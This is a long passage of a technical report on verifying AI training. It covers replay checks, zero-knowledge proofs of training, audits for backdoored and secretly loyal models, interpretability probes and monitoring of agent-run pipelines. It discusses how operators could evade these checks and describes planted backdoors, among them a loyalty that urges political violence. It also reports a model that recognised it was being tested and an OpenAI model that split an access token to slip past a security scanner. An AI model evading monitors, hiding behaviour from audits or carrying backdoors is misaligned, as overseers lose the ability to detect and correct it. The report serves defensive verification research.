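SciCheck's overall F1 scores were 0.966, 0.906 and 0.976 for the three kinds of model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a check misses cheats or rejects honest runs. In these tests, a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 0.40. SciCheck rejected no honest runs for two of the models and 4.4% for the third. The replays alone did as well as the full system on two models and slightly better on the third. They took less than 1.5 seconds for each submission, while the whole check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training the model again, mostly because of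 the verifier's own run. That run therefore seems not worth the time when checkpoints are available. All of these models had about 500,000 weights or fewer, and the cheats were not adapted to the system.

### Committing to every update

The calculation with 300 replays assumes that the verifier can re-run a single update. If there is a checkpoint only every 1,000 updates, a verifier testing update 57,640 has to start from the checkpoint at 57,000 and run 640 updates to get there. Three hundred updates chosen at random from 100,000 would fall in about 95 of the 100 stretches between checkpoints, so the verifier would end up re-running much of the training. If the operator commits to the state after every update, the verifier can check any update without running the ones before it, and 300 replays are only 0.3% of the run.

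Frequent commitments also close gaps between stretches. *SciCheck* acknowledges that its protocol does not require the stretches to form one continuous run, so a cheat could submit good stretches from one run and the finished model from another. Requiring each stretch to begin exactly where the last one ended would fix this.

The obvious problem is cost. Saving a 384-gigabyte checkpoint after each of 690,000 updates would take about 265 million gigabytes. Training Witnesses, the system that Liu and Sharma published in September 2026, keeps a small summary of the weights instead. (The name has nothing to do with the outside witnesses who co-sign a log.)

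To make the summary, called a sketch, the software multiplies each table of weights by a fixed table of random numbers with far fewer columns. A row of 1,000 weights might become a row of ten numbers. The software then calculates a digest of the result. Many different sets of weights produce the same ten numbers, so a change can leave the sketch unchanged, but Liu and Sharma prove that such a change must alter many weights in a row, at least 11 in this example.

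For each update, the system does the following:

1. It records a sketch of the weights, a digest of the optimizer's state and a digest of the data before the update.
2. After the update, it records the new sketch and the new digest of the optimizer's state.
3. It calculates a random number from these records, the previous record and a number that belongs to this run alone. The result selects about 1% of updates for replay.
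4. If it selects this update, it restores the earlier state, runs the update again and compares the results. It also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one, and replaces the signing key.

The choice in the third step depends on results that the operator has already committed to, so the operator cannot know in advance which updates will go unchecked and cheat only on those. Choosing this way also avoids a weakness in SciCheck, which reveals its choices gradually during the run. Once all ten have appeared, a dishonest operator knows that the rest of the run will not be checked. In Training Witnesses, every update, including the last, has a 1% chance of being checked.

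The replay runs on the operator's machine, straight after the original update and with the same compiled program, so differences between chips do not arise and the verifier needs no GPUs. The system limits the size of the compiled program because an operator could otherwise hide training data inside it.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Liu and Sharma's soundness theorem limits the chance that a dishonest run passes, for two kinds of cheating. If every update is honest but the released model did not come from the run, that chance is negligible. If some updates are dishonest, the limit depends on how well the changes are hidden.

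An update on undeclared data normally changes almost all the weights, so it should change the sketch, and a replay would then expose it. The system has a 1% chance of selecting each update for replay. With 300 altered updates, the chance that all of them go undetected is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

The theorem also has to allow for an attacker who builds a change that the sketch cannot show. A replay then exposes the change only if the one weight it compares exactly happens to be among those altered. If W is the number of weights in the model, g is the smallest number that a hidden change can touch, and p is the share of updates replayed, the limit for n altered updates is:

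chance of passing ≤ (1 − p × g/W)^n

Suppose a hidden change could alter as few as 100 of a model's 2 billion weights. With p at 1%, the theorem guarantees only a one-in-2-billion chance of catching each altered update. The guarantee is therefore negligible for large models, and the system depends on such tiny changes being useless to an attacker in practice.

Liu and Sharma took a model with 100 million weights and tried to change its answers to chosen texts while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch detected every attempt they report.

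The largest test used a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add almost 11 days to Olmo 3's 56-day run, which is a substantial delay but much less time than a second run would take. The overhead might be quite different on a cluster with thousands of GPUs.

### The program that must not be forged

All of this depends on the small program that calculates the sketches, chooses the updates and signs the records. It runs on the operator's machine, where the operator can read and change everything. Liu and Sharma protect it by obfuscation, scrambling the code so that nobody can understand it or extract the secret keys inside. They assume that the operator cannot forge what the program does, copy its code for use elsewhere, or alter it without spoiling the record. An operator that could do any of these could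 produce a valid record for a run that never happened.

The evidence for this assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that would pass, but the agent had not succeeded after eight hours. They describe this as a minimal exercise and did not commission a professional security audit. An operator with a valuable secret could spend months trying, with a team of specialists and many agents.

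They also describe a version that replaces the obfuscation with a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but this would be slower. Running the program in a trusted execution environment might be a practical compromise, though the verifier would then have to worry about the operator tampering with the hardware.

The verifier allows one attempt for each run number and rejects any run that the operator abandons. Otherwise, an operator could repeat a dishonest run until the random choices missed every altered update. But large runs often crash and restart, so the rule would need an exception for crashes, and a dishonest operator might then fake a crash.

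### Approved data that is already poisoned

A replay can confirm that the operator used the declared data, but not that the data was clean. If the signed dataset contains poisoned web pages, every replay will use the same pages and produce the same weights, including any backdoor.

Replay makes inspecting the data more useful, because an operator could otherwise show the verifier a clean dataset and train on another one. Replay gives the verifier good reason to believe that the model learned largely from the inspected dataset.

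### Data that does not exist until the run

In reinforcement learning, as explained earlier, the model produces much of its own training data, so the operator cannot commit to that data before the run starts. The operator can still commit to it as it appears. Before each update, it can log the tasks, the random seeds, the model's attempts and their scores. A verifier who selects that update later can check three things:

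- Running the approved grader on the recorded attempts should give the recorded scores. This would expose a grader that someone had altered.
- Training on those attempts and scores should lead to the recorded weights.
- The earlier checkpoint should produce the recorded attempts. Otherwise an operator could write attempts by hand, or generate thousands and keep only those that pushed the model in a chosen direction.

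The last of these is the hardest to check. Models choose each token partly at random, and even with the same seed, a tiny rounding difference can change one token, which can then change the rest of the attempt. The verifier can reduce this problem by feeding the recorded text back through the model and checking each token separately.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes a more general method for AI workflows whose results vary. The verifier repeats a step several times, measures how far each result is from the recorded one, and accepts the record if the median distance is small enough. A single repeat would be unreliable because chance variation can make a genuine record look false or a false one look genuine.

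Repeating the calculation, however many times, cannot verify a result that came from the outside world. An agent in training may search the web, call another company's software or read a live price, and the answer may be different an hour later. The operator therefore has to record the original answer, and the verifier has to use it in the replay. The replay confirms that the rest of the calculation fits the record, but not that the outside event took place. If the record contains a web page that led the grader to give full marks, the replay can show that the model trained on that result, but the verifier has only the operator's word that the website ever displayed the page.

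## Proving mathematically that training followed the rules

Replay checks only a sample of a run and requires the checker to handle the operator's checkpoints and data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would, in principle, remove both limits. The operator commits to its data and starting weights, trains the model, and then produces a short proof that the stated procedure, applied to that data and those starting weights, gives the final weights. A verifier can usually check the proof in under a minute and learns nothing else about the data or the weights. The main obstacle is that producing the proof for a language model takes thousands of times as much computation as training it.

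### One update, from commitment to proof

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 2, and makes predictions by multiplying w by an input x. The only training example has x = 3 and a correct answer of y = 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update is:

1. Prediction: p = w × x = 6
2. Error: e = p − y = 1
3. Gradient: g = e × x = 3
4. New weight: w′ = w − 0.1 × g = 1.7

The operator commits to the example, the old and new weights, and the values in between (6, 1 and 3). It then has to prove that these hidden numbers satisfy all four equations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does the same for language models in three phases, proving first the calculation of the model's output, then that of the gradients, and then the change to the weights.

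The verifier can check equations between hidden numbers because software can rewrite the equations as statements about polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If the verifier tests them at one random point out of about 2^254, a false statement has almost no chance of passing. The operator must commit to its numbers before it learns which point the verifier will test. In practice, the operator's software usually calculates the point from the digest of those commitments, so the two sides need not exchange messages.

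Training consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which adds up long lists of products. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the usual shortcut for checking these sums, the sumcheck protocol. It checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the operator proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a public table of correct pairs.

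These methods need exact whole numbers, so the software first scales and rounds everything. In the example, it could multiply the last equation by 10, giving 17 = 20 − 3. GPUs normally use floating-point numbers in training and round after each operation, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs ran. An operator would have to train in the whole-number format too in order to prove where its released weights came from.

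### Folding many proofs into one

If the operator proved each update separately, a run of 10,000 updates would leave the verifier with 10,000 proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas et al., 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that leaves the verifier with only one. After the first update, the operator proves that it was correct. After the second, the operator proves both that the second update was correct and that the first proof passes the verifier's check. Each later proof covers the one before it in the same way, so the last proof covers the whole run. Its size and checking time don't depend on the number of updates, and the operator can decide during the run when to stop.

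### What existing systems cost

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) starts with logistic regression, a simple statistical model, using 262,144 records with 1,024 measurements each. An ordinary computer can make one pass through that much data in roughly a second. The proof took just under ten minutes, after nearly an hour of preparation.

Kaizen can prove the training of a neural network that recognises images. Its 2024 preprint reported that proving each update took 22 minutes, and *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a later figure of 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes. A GPU would normally do the same update, on 16 images, in less than a tenth of a second, so even at the later figure the proof takes more than 8,800 times as long. Proving 10,000 updates would take over 100 days.

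*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ZkAudit, also from 2024, which works in two stages. The operator first proves that the training followed the rules, then answers an auditor's questions about the hidden data or model and proves that the answers are correct. The first stage takes more than five minutes per update on a small image network, again thousands of times as long as the update itself.

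*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports proving each update in less than a second for a network as large as Kaizen's. It combines the proofs of different layers and updates without following the order of training. An ordinary update probably takes a few thousandths of a second, so proving it still slows training a hundredfold or more. The two systems' networks and designs differ too much for a fair comparison.

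For language models, the published proofs cover only LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Liao and colleagues proved single updates, each on one training example, for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Xia and colleagues later ran the same system (since renamed VeriLoRA) on a model with 7 billion weights and compared proving an update with performing it normally on the same machine. Proving took 5,000 times as long with 64 tokens of text and 11,100 times as long with 2,048. At those rates, an hour of ordinary fine-tuning would need seven to fifteen months of proving on the same GPU. The proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one update, these values took up about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total across the layers, which the software handled one at a time.

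Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* that proving a complete fine-tuning run is already feasible. Their system ties the released model to a public starting point, a declared training program and a committed dataset. Xia and colleagues list its proving time as 17 to 31 seconds per update but could not find the model size, so nobody can work out the slowdown from these figures.

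| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights | About 70 minutes for the run, including preparation | 350 MB |
| zkDL | 10 million weights | Under 1 second per update | Not available |
| Kaizen | 10 million weights | 15 minutes per update | 1.6 MB for the whole run |
| ZkAudit | 3.5 million weights | 5.5 minutes per update | 9 kB per update |
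| zkLoRA | 3 to 13 billion weights, LoRA only | 2 to 4 minutes per update, plus 3 to 9 minutes for commitments | 136 to 233 MB of commitments |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | Not given, LoRA only | 17 to 31 seconds per update | Not available |

Mistakes in the software can also undermine a proof, even when the mathematics is sound. Xia and colleagues worked with a revised version of zkLLM, a program that proves the calculations a language model makes when it processes a text. They found that someone could change the values of the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code never tied those values to the claim being proved.

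An operator can avoid the computation needed to prove every update by proving something about the finished model instead. In Liang and colleagues' design, the operator commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some test texts, and the operator proves how well the model predicts them. By adding up separate benchmarks for the main operations, Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, however long the training took. The method proves only a test score, although the paper's title calls it a proof of training, so it could easily miss a backdoor.

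### A plan for frontier models

Nobody has come close to proving a frontier training run. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that existing methods would multiply its cost by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could bring the overhead down to between 2% and 10%, with a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. Their design combines proofs with replay and network taps:

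1. Before training, the operator commits to the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure.
2. During training, the GPUs calculate digests of six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every update. Taps or specialised network cards record digests of the traffic between machines.
3. An auditor later picks some updates and, within them, some random entries in the tables of numbers.
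4. The operator re-runs those calculations and proves that the chosen entries match the recorded digests and follow from the stated procedure.

The proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, so the operator could train in the normal format.

Most of the saving comes from checking much less, since the auditor samples only 4,605 entries from a typical table. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 10^−20, by the same formula as for sampled replays. But if only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance of finding any of them is about 0.5%.

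The auditor would also sample the updates. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one complete update would take seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. They assume a $100 million run of 100,000 updates, so computing each update costs about $1,000. Proving all 100,000 would cost $1.4 billion. Their example budget of $326,000 pays for ten complete updates and 10,600 smaller checks, most of which cover a single operation. If an attacker altered just one update, the chance that the auditor would check any part of it is at most 11%, and the check might examine an operation that the attacker had not changed.

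The design is better suited to catching large violations, such as training on far more data than declared. If the operator used α times the declared data, Q random checks of the inputs would catch it with probability 1 − α^−Q. A 99% chance of detection would take 7 checks if the operator used twice the declared data, 49 if it used 10% extra, and 463 if it used 1% extra. These checks could help a regulator enforce a limit on training compute, which is the design's first intended use.

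### What the team measured and what it projects

The design requires training to be exactly repeatable, so the team measured how much this slows it. On eight H100 GPUs, it slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for texts of 8,192. For one common way of splitting a model across the GPUs in a machine, the repeatable settings cut the speed of communication between GPUs by 64% to 89%. The team proposes custom software to fix this but has not built it.

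The overall figure of 2% to 10% is a projection. It applies the slowdown measured on eight GPUs to a model almost 60 times as large, which would train on thousands of GPUs. It also adds 0.5% to 1.5% for calculating digests, which assumes better software than the version described in the paper, where the overhead was 1.6% to 3.3%. The overhead of proving depends on an estimated number of constraints (the small equations a proof has to satisfy) for each multiplication, and on a proving speed that the paper says may be optimistic.

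The proving system does not exist yet. According to the authors, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. They call this the riskiest part of their plan, which they would have to redesign if they met a fundamental obstacle. Their first target is a model with a million weights, about 1/400,000 as many as Llama 3.1 405B has.

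The plan also depends on several assumptions:

- The auditor can record all traffic between machines at 400 gigabits per second or more, either with its own taps or with network cards it trusts. Traffic inside a machine stays invisible.
- Engineers can work out which bytes on the network correspond to which numbers in the training calculation.
- The operator keeps enough data to re-run any chosen update. Storing the weights from just 100 updates would take 81 terabytes, so older updates would need an exact replay from a checkpoint.
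- The run is pre-training at a single site, and the model is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token.

The last assumption rules out a lot of current practice, because several leading models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use only a fraction of their weights for each token. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning either. The paper lists thirteen open problems and states that its 36-month timeline depends on coordinated progress on them. It is a useful research plan, but its evidence does not yet justify the word "possible" in its title.

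### What a perfect proof would leave open

Even a flawless proof, like a replay, would not show that the committed data was clean. If the data is secret, the verifier cannot inspect it either. The operator could let someone else inspect the data before committing to it, or prove that a public filter flags very little of it, but a filter detects only the problems its designers thought to look for.

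The proof would not show that the stated procedure was a good one either. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that an operator who chooses the random seed can also bias the model and still prove that every update was correct. For example, the operator could try a thousand seeds and keep the run that best suited its purposes. Tan and colleagues propose proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one for the data. This works only for convex problems, such as logistic regression, which have no low points other than the best one where training can get stuck. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the verifier still needs a seed that the operator cannot choose.

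A proof about one run also does not show that there were no others. Comparing digests can confirm that the released model came from the proved run, but the verifier has nothing to compare for a second model that the operator keeps for its own use. The taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design would reveal extra updates on the monitored machines, because the amount of traffic would not match the declared number of updates. But like Cankaya's taps, they would miss a run in a hidden data centre.

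## Testing the finished model for signs of tampering

Replays and proofs both need records from the training run. If the operator kept none, or the verifier suspects forgery, the main evidence left is the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box tests, which use only the model's answers, from white-box tests, which examine its weights or internal activity.

Either kind of test requires a working copy of the right model, which the verifier may not have. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, describes METR's difficulties after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found successful forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It also could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. An operator that expects audits should therefore keep its important checkpoints in usable form.

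### An experiment with secretly loyal models

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger deliberately altered models and then audited them. They used an open model, Qwen-2.5-Instruct, in three sizes, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each altered model would encourage a user to commit extreme acts, such as political violence or sabotage, to help one particular politician, but only if the user had already expressed extreme views favouring that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

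The audits were all black-box. Five methods used fixed prompts:

- asking the model directly about its loyalties
- writing the first words of its answer
- writing the first words of a private planning note
- dropping the chat format and giving it a text to continue
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each method produced 30 responses per model at each level of knowledge. Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an AI agent that plans and holds its own test conversations, 20 times per model at each level. They checked the results by hand.

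| What the auditor knew | Loyalty found with fixed prompts | Loyalty found with Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | None |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | None |
| The condition, but not the politician | 0% | None |
| The politician, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the method and model | Scores close to those of unaltered models |
| Both | 18% for the 7-billion model | 40% to 50% of audits |

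Zero in 30 responses is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, but every method scored zero in 30 on every model until the auditor knew the politician's name. The best result without full knowledge was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly.

The result in the last row is weaker than it looks, because Petri's conversations also drew loyal-looking answers from unaltered models when the instructions included both facts. This happened in 70% of audits of the smallest unaltered model but only 40% of audits of its altered version, so an auditor who compared the two would have suspected the wrong one.

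A specific suspicion is easier to confirm. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed-prompt audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians' names. The loyalty appeared in 18% of responses for the politician the model was actually loyal to and 4% to 8% for the others. But an auditor who had to consider 50 politicians and 20 conditions would have 1,000 combinations to test, which would take 20,000 Petri audits at 20 per combination.

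The samples were small, and the loyalty was less reliable in Petri's conversations than in the original tests. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-funded attacker could make the loyalty more reliable. That would make the model more dangerous, though it might also make the loyalty easier to trigger in an audit.

### Going back to the training data

In the same study, Lamerton and Roger tested whether an auditor could find the problem in the data instead. They trained three more 7-billion-parameter models, with poisoned loyalty examples making up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then read 100 random transcripts from each dataset and rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. At 12.5%, five of the seven transcripts it rated 5 were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three.

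These figures measure how often a top rating was right, not what share of the poisoned transcripts the monitor found. A random sample of 100 transcripts would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned transcripts. It also gave that rating to two clean transcripts each time, or about 2% of the clean ones. At that rate, a million clean transcripts would produce about 20,000 false alarms.

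Even so, the monitor did far better than the black-box audits. On these three models, audits using fixed prompts detected the loyalty in at most 3% of responses, even when the auditor knew which politician was involved. A suspicious transcript also gives a reviewer something specific to investigate.

Sampling would not work against much rarer poison. The 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues made up such a tiny share of the data that a random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly include none of them. The monitor would have to read all the data, and someone would have to deal with the false alarms. Lamerton and Roger also warn that attackers can write training data that looks harmless to a monitor. The verifier also needs evidence, which replay can provide, that the model was trained on this data.

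### Comparing the model with a trusted checkpoint

If the verifier trusts an earlier checkpoint, it can look for what has changed since. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, used this approach to find models that insert an attacker's chosen words whenever they do a certain task. The task itself sets off the behaviour, so there is no trigger phrase to find. One of their poisoned models mentioned Guatemala in 87% of the short verses it wrote.

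Their method has two stages:

1. Give the earlier and later models the same prompts from 141 tasks, and compare the probabilities they assign to each next word. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. Collect 90 answers from each model on each of those tasks. Flag the later model if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers and in none of the earlier model's.

The main test used 108 poisoned versions of a model with 8 billion weights, and the method identified the right task in 56 of them. The attack had worked well in only 53 of the 108, and the method found 45 of those. It also flagged one of 30 clean models, which had simply learned to write "make sure" in its summaries.

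The second stage needs the earlier checkpoint to distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues specified which task the second stage should examine but removed the comparison with the earlier model's answers. It flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones.

The method works much less well if the auditor does not think to test the poisoned task. When the team removed that task from the list of 141, the method passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Diff Mining, another comparison method from May 2026, does not require the auditor to guess the bias. According to MATS, a research training programme, it found more than a third of the biases that researchers had planted. No comparison can reveal a backdoor that was already in the earlier checkpoint, so auditors need separate evidence about that checkpoint.

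### Searching for triggers and suspected behaviours

A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase can be easier to detect, because the model may have memorised some of the poisoned examples. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from the model and looks for phrases that recur. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

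The method also depends on the memorised text appearing in the model's output. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from that model was related to the backdoor. That text stood out when the researchers compared the model's internal activity with a second model's, and it gave them a lead, although it would not have triggered the backdoor.

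*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to avoid searching for a trigger. The auditor writes a few hundred examples that openly show a suspected behaviour and briefly trains the model on them, letting only about 3% to 25% of the added LoRA weights change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns to show it faster than one that does not. Every model learns the behaviour if too many weights can change, and none does if too few can.

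The team planted five behaviours, such as ignoring clear dangers, in five models. Ten kinds of prompt-based attack did not distinguish these models from clean ones, but the brief training did. It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is better evidence. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. When training could change only 5% of its weights, the model reached 64% of its score from unrestricted training for this behaviour, and 0% for two behaviours it was not known to have.

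The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, and needs a clean model or an unrelated behaviour for comparison. Kane and colleagues did not test the method on secret loyalties. If it did work on them, an auditor with 50 possible politicians and 20 possible conditions would have to check 50 cases instead of 1,000. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

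### Reading the model's internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. One simple tool is a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in the activations, such as one that accompanies a lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes meant to detect sabotage and unspoken deception. On the largest models, most probes scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

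A probe can detect deception only while it is happening, so it will miss a backdoor that nothing in the audit triggers. Probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use. Finding a backdoor inside the model does not necessarily make it possible to remove. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the trigger found internal features that indicated its presence almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the model's response.

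*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more flexible tool from Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction.

The team tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit known flaws in the program that graded it. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that such graders give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. An AI agent had to discover the motive. It sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, using only the written descriptions and conversations with the model. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that splits activations into separate features,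 did not help.

The training data was still very useful when the agent searched the right part of it. When the agent had only the pre-training data, it often found the incriminating documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. It did worse when it also had the fine-tuning data, because it assumed the problem had started there and mostly searched that part.

The written descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. Their content also depends on the layer chosen, and descriptions of a later layer included some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

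Tools that turn activations into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring, but the company's interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. It did so partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which leaves less text for a black-box monitor to check.

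### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has poisoned a model, and tests it with Sun and colleagues' method. The detection rate is 56 in 108, or 52%, and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 30, or 3.3%. (A second set of 48 clean models gave a similar false-alarm rate.) Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged model is poisoned:

chance after a flag = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

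Out of 1,000 such models, 10 would be poisoned, and the method would flag about 5 of them. It would also flag 33 of the 990 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has about a 14% chance of being poisoned. About 5 poisoned models and 957 clean ones would pass, so a pass lowers the chance from 1% to 0.5%.

The table also includes a verifier who starts out more suspicious, perhaps because part of the log is missing. The last column uses the detection rate for a task not on the auditor's list (8 in 108) and assumes the same false-alarm rate.

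| Chance of poisoning before the test | After a flag | After a pass | After a pass, if the poisoned task is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 0.5% | 0.96% |
| 10% | 63% | 5.2% | 9.6% |

Repeating the test would not help much, because its mistakes are not random. In three runs with different random seeds, it flagged the same clean model each time.

A 14% chance is a reason to investigate, but it is not proof. The method also identifies the task and the suspicious words, so the auditor can ask the model for more verses and see whether Guatemala keeps appearing. If the auditor can produce the behaviour on demand, there is little doubt that something is wrong with the model, but the cause may not be tampering. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced this to badly translated training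 examples.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests at first found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

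How strongly a pass suggests that a model is unaltered depends on how often the test detects that kind of alteration, which a verifier can measure by planting examples, and on whether the attacker knows about the test. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, analysed only the weights of small models and found part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. The same method found it in 0 of 16 when the attacker had adapted to the test. Verifiers therefore have good reason to keep the details of their tests from anyone who can alter the pipeline.

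## Checking a pipeline that AI agents run for months

A verifier can test a finished model only after the operator has paid for all of its training. In a six-month run, it is much cheaper to find an unapproved alteration within days and go back to a checkpoint saved before it. Operators cannot count on staff to notice an alteration by chance. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents can now complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, but between those decisions the agents may make hundreds of changes that nobody looks at.

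### Why the original manifest goes out of date

Large training runs often stop and restart. Some of the best public figures, though now dated, come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta had planned 47 of them, for reasons that included firmware upgrades and changes to the settings or the data. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and most came from hardware problems. Engineers had to do significant work by hand only three times, because software handled the rest.

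At that rate, a 180-day run would have about 1,550 interruptions. Newer chips may fail more or less often, but today's clusters can be much larger, which means more failures. Each restart gives an attacker another chance to swap the checkpoint file. Failed machines also need replacements, which may have different firmware or drivers.

Some faults don't stop the run. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. Meta blamed this for six of its unexpected interruptions, or one every nine days, but that figure leaves out any corruption that nobody noticed. In its first Gemini report, from 2023, Google said it expected such an event to affect training every week or two.

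A wrong number can enter the weights, and every later update then builds on it. If a verifier replays that stretch of training on healthy chips, the result may not match the recorded checkpoint, just as if someone had tampered with the run. If two other machines re-run the stretch and their results match each other but not the record, something went wrong in the original run, and testing the original chips may show whether they caused the mismatch. The operator and verifier can also agree in advance on how many faults to expect. At Meta's rate there would be about 20 in 180 days, so an operator who blamed 60 mismatches on faulty chips would need to explain why there were so many.

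After a few months of this, the pipeline will no longer match the original manifest or anyone's memory of it. The verifier therefore needs an up-to-date baseline, which it can calculate by applying every approved change in the tamper-evident log, in order, to the original manifest.

### Comparing the pipeline with its last approved state

A workable procedure for a long run has five parts:

1. At fixed intervals, and at every restart, a program that the working agents cannot alter calculates the digests of the code, settings, graders, software and data in use. It compares them with the up-to-date baseline.
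2. If it finds a difference that nobody approved, it raises an alarm and stops the run from continuing past the next checkpoint until someone has explained the difference.
3. Agents may make small changes within limits that a person has set. Anything beyond those limits waits for a person.
4. A separate party, which did not propose the change and does not report to whoever did, approves it with its own key.
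5. The operator keeps earlier checkpoints, with signed digests, in storage that the agents can read but not write to.

The limits in the third part have to apply to the total change since a person last approved the pipeline. Suppose agents may raise the learning rate by up to 2% at a time. Thirty-five increases of 2% would double it, although each was within the limit.

OpenAI had a similar problem when it used a long-running model internally. A scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into pieces that the scanner did not recognise and reassembled them later. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long task can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Its new monitor therefore reviews the sequence as well as the individual actions, and can pause the session.

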